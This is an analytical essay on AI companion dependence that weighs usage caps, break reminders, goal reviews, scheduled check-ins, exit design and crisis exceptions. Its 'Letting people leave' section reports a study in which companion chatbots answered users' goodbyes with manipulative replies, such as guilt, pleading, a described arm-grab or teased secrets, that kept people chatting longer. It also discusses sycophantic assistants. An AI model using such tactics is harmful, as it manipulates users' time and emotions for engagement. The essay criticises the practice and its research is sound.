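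The best evidence for restricting adults' access is the trial in which people gave up AI assistants for two weeks and became slightly less lonely. It doesn't support a daily cap in particular, because the benefit didn't depend on how many minutes people had been spending with AI. The crisis-line studies also offer little support, since most trials of limits measured the number of calls rather than how callers were doing.

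A cap is also easy to get round, because someone who reaches the limit in one app can open another, where the AI has no record of the previous fifty minutes.

### What happens when a companion changes or disappears

The main objection to closing access is that losing an AI confidant can hurt users. De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each of two major updates. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, and in August 2025 OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. Boles reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some users described their chatbot as "gone" or as having become someone else.

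Among the posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These percentages don't show how many users became depressed, because they cover only posts about loss and the researchers counted words without assessing anyone clinically. Angry people also post more after an unwelcome update, so the share of negative posts can triple even if the share of unhappy users does not.

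Still, the pattern appeared in two quite different products, one of which most people use for practical tasks. Both changes also had a protective side, which shows that a change can be right and still cause real distress on the day it happens. Replika acted after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors, but the change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom took it as a romantic rejection. Making ChatGPT less sycophantic was probably good for many users in the long run.

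Companies could give notice and reduce access gradually. China's rules require notice before a provider closes a service. Users reacted less strongly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had announced in advance, than to Replika's sudden change. But Replika's users also had more intimate relationships to lose, so the notice may have made no difference. Neither update was a time limit, and a person who gets an hour a day with the same companion has lost much less than one whose companion no longer responds as if they had a relationship.

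### Break reminders

A reminder lets the user decide whether to keep chatting. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) required reminders from January 2026 for users the company knows are minors. Adam's Law will replace that requirement with broader protections for children. New York has required a similar notice for users of all ages since November 2025, and OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025.

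| Rule or product | Who gets the reminder | When | What it tells them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Known minors | At least every 3 hours of continuing conversation | Take a break; this is an AI |
| New York | Everyone | At the start, then at least every 3 hours | This is not a human |
| China | Everyone | Every 2 hours of continuous use | Watch the time |
| ChatGPT | Everyone | During long sessions | Consider a break |

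China's rules also include a pop-up for people who show signs of dependence, telling them that an AI wrote what they are reading. The two-hour reminder doesn't require such signs, according to City-Yuwa Partners' full translation (2026).

Hardly any of the users described so far would see a reminder that appears only after two or three hours. The night-time worrier stops after five minutes each time. Sahandi and Banks's average user talks for 5.5 hours a week, or 47 minutes a day. Even the median user of the app Ash, with 39 recorded hours in four weeks, averages 84 minutes a day. On an average day, these people could do all their talking in one sitting and still finish before the first reminder. The rules address very long sessions, which do happen, but the worrier's problem is frequent short visits, and each new visit resets the timer.

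Auer and Griffiths (2015), in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting*, studied whether online gamblers stopped when a reminder appeared after 1,000 games in a row. With a plain message, 0.67% of those sessions ended there, compared with 1.39% when the message added that few people play so long and that a break often helps. The rate was roughly twice as high with the fuller message, but players still carried on in nearly 99% of sessions. The study compared different periods and did not randomise players. Someone who has just played 1,000 games may also be harder to interrupt than someone chatting about their day.

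Reminding users that they are talking to a machine may do even less. Sahandi and Banks found that people could feel cared for by an AI without believing that it had a mind, so many users already know what the pop-up tells them. The reminder could even be unkind to someone who has just confided that they have nobody else. But it might matter a great deal to the few people who do become confused about what they are talking to. Liu Xiaochun, a Chinese legal scholar quoted by Xinhua, wants systems to give the reminder when users begin to confuse virtual connections with real ones, which seems better than giving it after a set amount of time.

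Break reminders cost almost nothing to add and take nothing away from users. They are worthwhile if even one person in a hundred puts the phone down and goes to sleep. They stop being worthwhile only if a company or regulator treats them as having dealt with dependence.

### Agreeing a goal, checking progress and tapering

Therapy ends because someone eventually asks whether it has done its job. An AI confidant could ask too, by agreeing with the user early on what the conversations are for, and returning to the question later. Suppose someone starts talking to an AI because they dread going back to work after an illness. It could go like this:

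1. In the first conversation, the AI asks what they would like to be different in a month. They say they want to be back at work and sleeping through the night.
2. The AI asks for a few facts it can check later, such as how many nights they slept badly last week and whether they have spoken to their manager.
3. After two weeks or so, it asks about the same facts.
4. If things are better, it suggests talking every few days, then weekly, and says that they can come back at any time.
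5. If nothing has changed, it tries another approach or suggests other help. If things are worse, it does this sooner and more firmly.

The questions should be about sleep, work and other people, because users' approval is a poor guide to whether an AI is helping. They should also allow for people who improve slowly or whose progress stalls before resuming.

The evidence for review points comes from human services. Robinson and colleagues inferred their advice on when to hold reviews from clinic records and did not test it. The evidence for tapering is clinicians' habits and one trial of booster sessions. A simpler reason to expect some benefit with an AI is that responsive regulation depends on people noticing that they are well enough to stop. One of Eom and Renner's interviewees noticed without help and deleted the chatbot after six months. Others may only need to be asked whether they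 still need it.

A review requires the AI to remember what the person said two weeks ago. Eichen and Leong report that Adam's Law will require companies to turn off lasting memory by default for children. This makes sense if memory deepens attachment, although memory made little difference to most outcomes in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. But an AI without memory treats every conversation as the first, as Lifeline used to do with its callers, so it can't tell a teenager that this is the twentieth night they have asked the same thing. A narrower memory, holding only the goal and a few numbers that the user can see and delete, might allow reviews with less risk of deepening attachment.

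Some people want only company and may feel that a review is a polite attempt to get rid of them. The contented housebound user could reasonably say that they talk to the AI for the conversation itself. The review would then cover only whether they still see the people they used to see.

A harder objection is that the company may earn more if users never finish. It could set goals too vague to reach, or advise users to continue at every review. This would be harder to hide if companies published the share of users who reach their goal and then use the AI less, though they would have to agree on what counts as reaching a goal.

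### Scheduled check-ins

The person and the AI could also agree on regular times to talk, so that contact doesn't depend on impulse. The worrier might have ten minutes at seven each evening. If the worry returns at one in the morning, they write it down for the next talk. CBT therapists use a similar exercise. People put off worrying until a set time, and often find that the worry has shrunk by then.

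Scheduled check-ins have some of the more encouraging evidence from crisis lines. Calls dropped after Lifeline staff began phoning selected frequent callers at calm moments, though the trial had no reported control group. An AI could keep such appointments with any number of people at almost no cost.

But a schedule doesn't guarantee that people will want the AI less. Kirk and colleagues' participants kept to the researchers' timetable, and on average they still grew sadder over the month about the chats ending. Scheduled check-ins can also increase total contact. Someone who goes from talking to an AI twice a week to talking to it daily has more than three times as many conversations.

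A check-in that the user asked for can have the same wording as a notification sent to bring back someone who hasn't opened the app recently. One way to keep the two separate is to let only the user schedule check-ins, and to end them after a few weeks unless the user renews them. Adam's Law will require companies to switch off push notifications for children by default.

Lifeline offered scheduled calls in addition to an open line, so people in danger didn't have to wait for their next scheduled call. An AI could also keep a schedule while letting the user talk at other times. If the worrier comes back at one in the morning, the AI can ask whether this is the worry they had agreed to leave until seven.

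### What the AI does during the conversation

The measures discussed so far change when people talk to an AI. How the AI responds may matter more, since it can use the same half hour to reassure someone about a fear for the sixth time or to help them face it.

Practising skills has reasonable support from the trials of treatment chatbots and the experiment on preparing for difficult conversations. The evidence for encouraging human contact is weaker and comes mainly from the Flourish trial, which could not isolate the effect of the app's suggestions.

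How an AI encourages people to contact others probably matters. Telling a lonely person to reach out to friends may only remind them that they have none. An AI could instead ask who they last enjoyed talking to and help them write that person a two-line message. Many of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed were avoiding others because they didn't want to be a burden, and a short message can test whether they would be.

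An AI dealing with repeated reassurance seeking should first answer the question properly. A flutter in the chest is occasionally serious, and someone asking about it for the first time needs to know which symptoms call for a doctor. If they ask again with no new symptom, the AI could support them without reassuring them again. It could point out that the last answer helped for about ten minutes, and offer to stay with them while the feeling passes. This approach follows from what psychologists think keeps people seeking reassurance, but it still needs a trial with an AI. The AI could also mistake a real change in symptoms for more worry, so it should give a fresh answer to any new detail.

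Users may dislike an AI that declines to reassure them at one in the morning, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that people tended to prefer an AI that agreed with them. Some users will leave it for an AI that does reassure them.

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. When someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of it. Anthropic also wants people to return to Claude because it is of real value to them, not out of compulsion.

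This test works well in some cases. The housebound user would probably endorse a daily chat, and the worrier, if asked over breakfast, would probably not endorse six rounds of questions. But the worrier talks to the AI at one in the morning, when another answer seems like the right thing. The AI would have to ask at a calmer time, such as a review point. The constitution describes how Anthropic intends Claude to behave, and only studies of real conversations can show how often it does.

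### Letting people leave

Some companion apps make it harder to stop chatting. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what happens when a user says goodbye. Users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three chatbot datasets, and in more than 50% of very long conversations.

The researchers then tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user for four exchanges and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers read each reply and judged whether it was emotionally manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% for these five apps. The sixth, Flourish, produced none, so an app can hold this kind of conversation without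 manipulating a user who says goodbye. The companies may have changed their apps since.

The team tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 US adults chat with an AI called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave a randomly assigned reply, and participants could then stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards |
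|---|---|---|
| Wishes the person a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Pleads that it exists only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complains that they are leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer before they go | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Describes grabbing them by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

In the paper's headline result, manipulation raised engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large because people who got a plain goodbye sent almost nothing. The most effective reply added 82 seconds to the conversation. That might matter to a company with millions of users, but one such reply is unlikely to seriously disrupt anyone's night.

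In 250 conversations that continued, 75% of participants repeated that they were leaving and 43% replied politely, some even to the AI that had "grabbed" them. When the AI hinted at a secret, people stayed out of curiosity. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer, and enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. However, participants were leaving because the researchers told them to, and they had talked to Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might feel much guiltier about leaving.

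These replies are hard to justify. In some role-play, a character who is sad to see the user go may be part of the fiction the user chose, but the company could still let users turn such replies off and stop sending them when a user says they need to sleep. The replies also carry a commercial risk, since in a further experiment they made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others.

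Chinese law requires providers of anthropomorphic AI services to offer an easy way out, stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and not use further conversation to obstruct the exit. It's unclear whether a chatbot that asks "You're leaving already?" breaks that rule if the exit button works. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) describes a wider clause that forbids providers to pander to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or their real relationships suffer. Regulators will have to decide when pandering reaches that point. The fines are small, at most about $30,000 even when someone comes to harm, but the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service.

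Of these measures, letting people leave has the most direct evidence and the fewest drawbacks, because it doesn't restrict anyone who wants to stay. But it doesn't help worriers, who leave easily each time and then come back.

### Why crisis access should not depend on past use

Any limit needs an exception for emergencies that applies however much the person has already talked, because people who call crisis lines very often are at least as likely to be suicidal as other callers. LifeLine International advises services to treat frequent calling as a behaviour to manage, without judging the person's motives or character.

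A cap is also likely to cut people off at the worst time, because they talk more on bad nights. As an invented example, suppose a user is in crisis on 10 nights out of 1,000, and a daily cap cuts the conversation short on 60% of crisis nights (6) and 5% of ordinary nights (about 50). Crisis nights are then 1% of all nights but about 11% of the nights cut short. The same thing happens whenever distress makes people talk for longer.

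The laws already treat crisis support separately. California's SB 243 prohibits companion chatbots from talking to users of any age unless the operator has a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes referral to a crisis service. Under Adam's Law, if a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the operator must also notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. In China, the provider must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

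People may learn to mention suicide to get past the cap. The 24-hour pause after self-harm in dialectical behaviour therapy addresses a similar problem, but therapists make an exception for threats to life. An AI should too, because the risk that someone dies after being wrongly doubted outweighs a few wasted minutes. It can make the exception less tempting by limiting the crisis conversation to safety, the next few hours and how to reach a human being, without resuming the role-play or discussing the flutter again.

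### Three users under the same rules

The following example is hypothetical and based on reasoning rather than data. Three adults use the same AI confidant, which limits use to one hour a day, shows a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and has a review after two weeks. The reminder row assumes there is no cap, to show what each measure would do alone.

| | Grieving user | Night-time worrier | Contented housebound user |
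|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 90 minutes a night in week one, 70 in week two | Six 5-minute exchanges a night | 3 hours a day, mostly in one sitting |
| Daily cap | Takes away 4 hours 40 minutes over two weeks | Never takes effect | Takes away 28 hours over two weeks |
| Reminder | Never appears | Never appears | Appears most days |
| Review | Use is falling, and a sister visits on Sundays | Still six questions a night, and no less worried | Sleeps well, and still sees the neighbour |
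| Sensible response | Carry on, and ask again in a month | Stop repeating answers, practise waiting, suggest a therapist | Carry on, and check on the neighbour in a few months |

The cap removes the most time from the person who seems to be doing best and doesn't affect the one who most needs a change. A lower cap of 20 minutes would cut the worrier off after the fourth answer. That might help, since they would have to get through the rest of the night without another answer and could find that nothing terrible happened. But they might just as well wake their partner or search the internet until dawn. The housebound user would be left with 20 minutes of company a day.

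The reminder affects only the housebound user, who already knows how long the conversation has lasted and has nowhere else to be. The review does better because it includes questions about what is happening in each person's life. If the neighbour stopped visiting in the spring, the housebound user's minutes of use might not change, and only a question about the neighbour would reveal this.

These three examples also favor the review because the users are all adults who answer honestly. A fifteen-year-old who role-plays until four in the morning but reports sleeping fine would pass every review, whereas a cap would at least get them to bed. The review also relies on the company to act on a worrying answer, even from one of its best customers.
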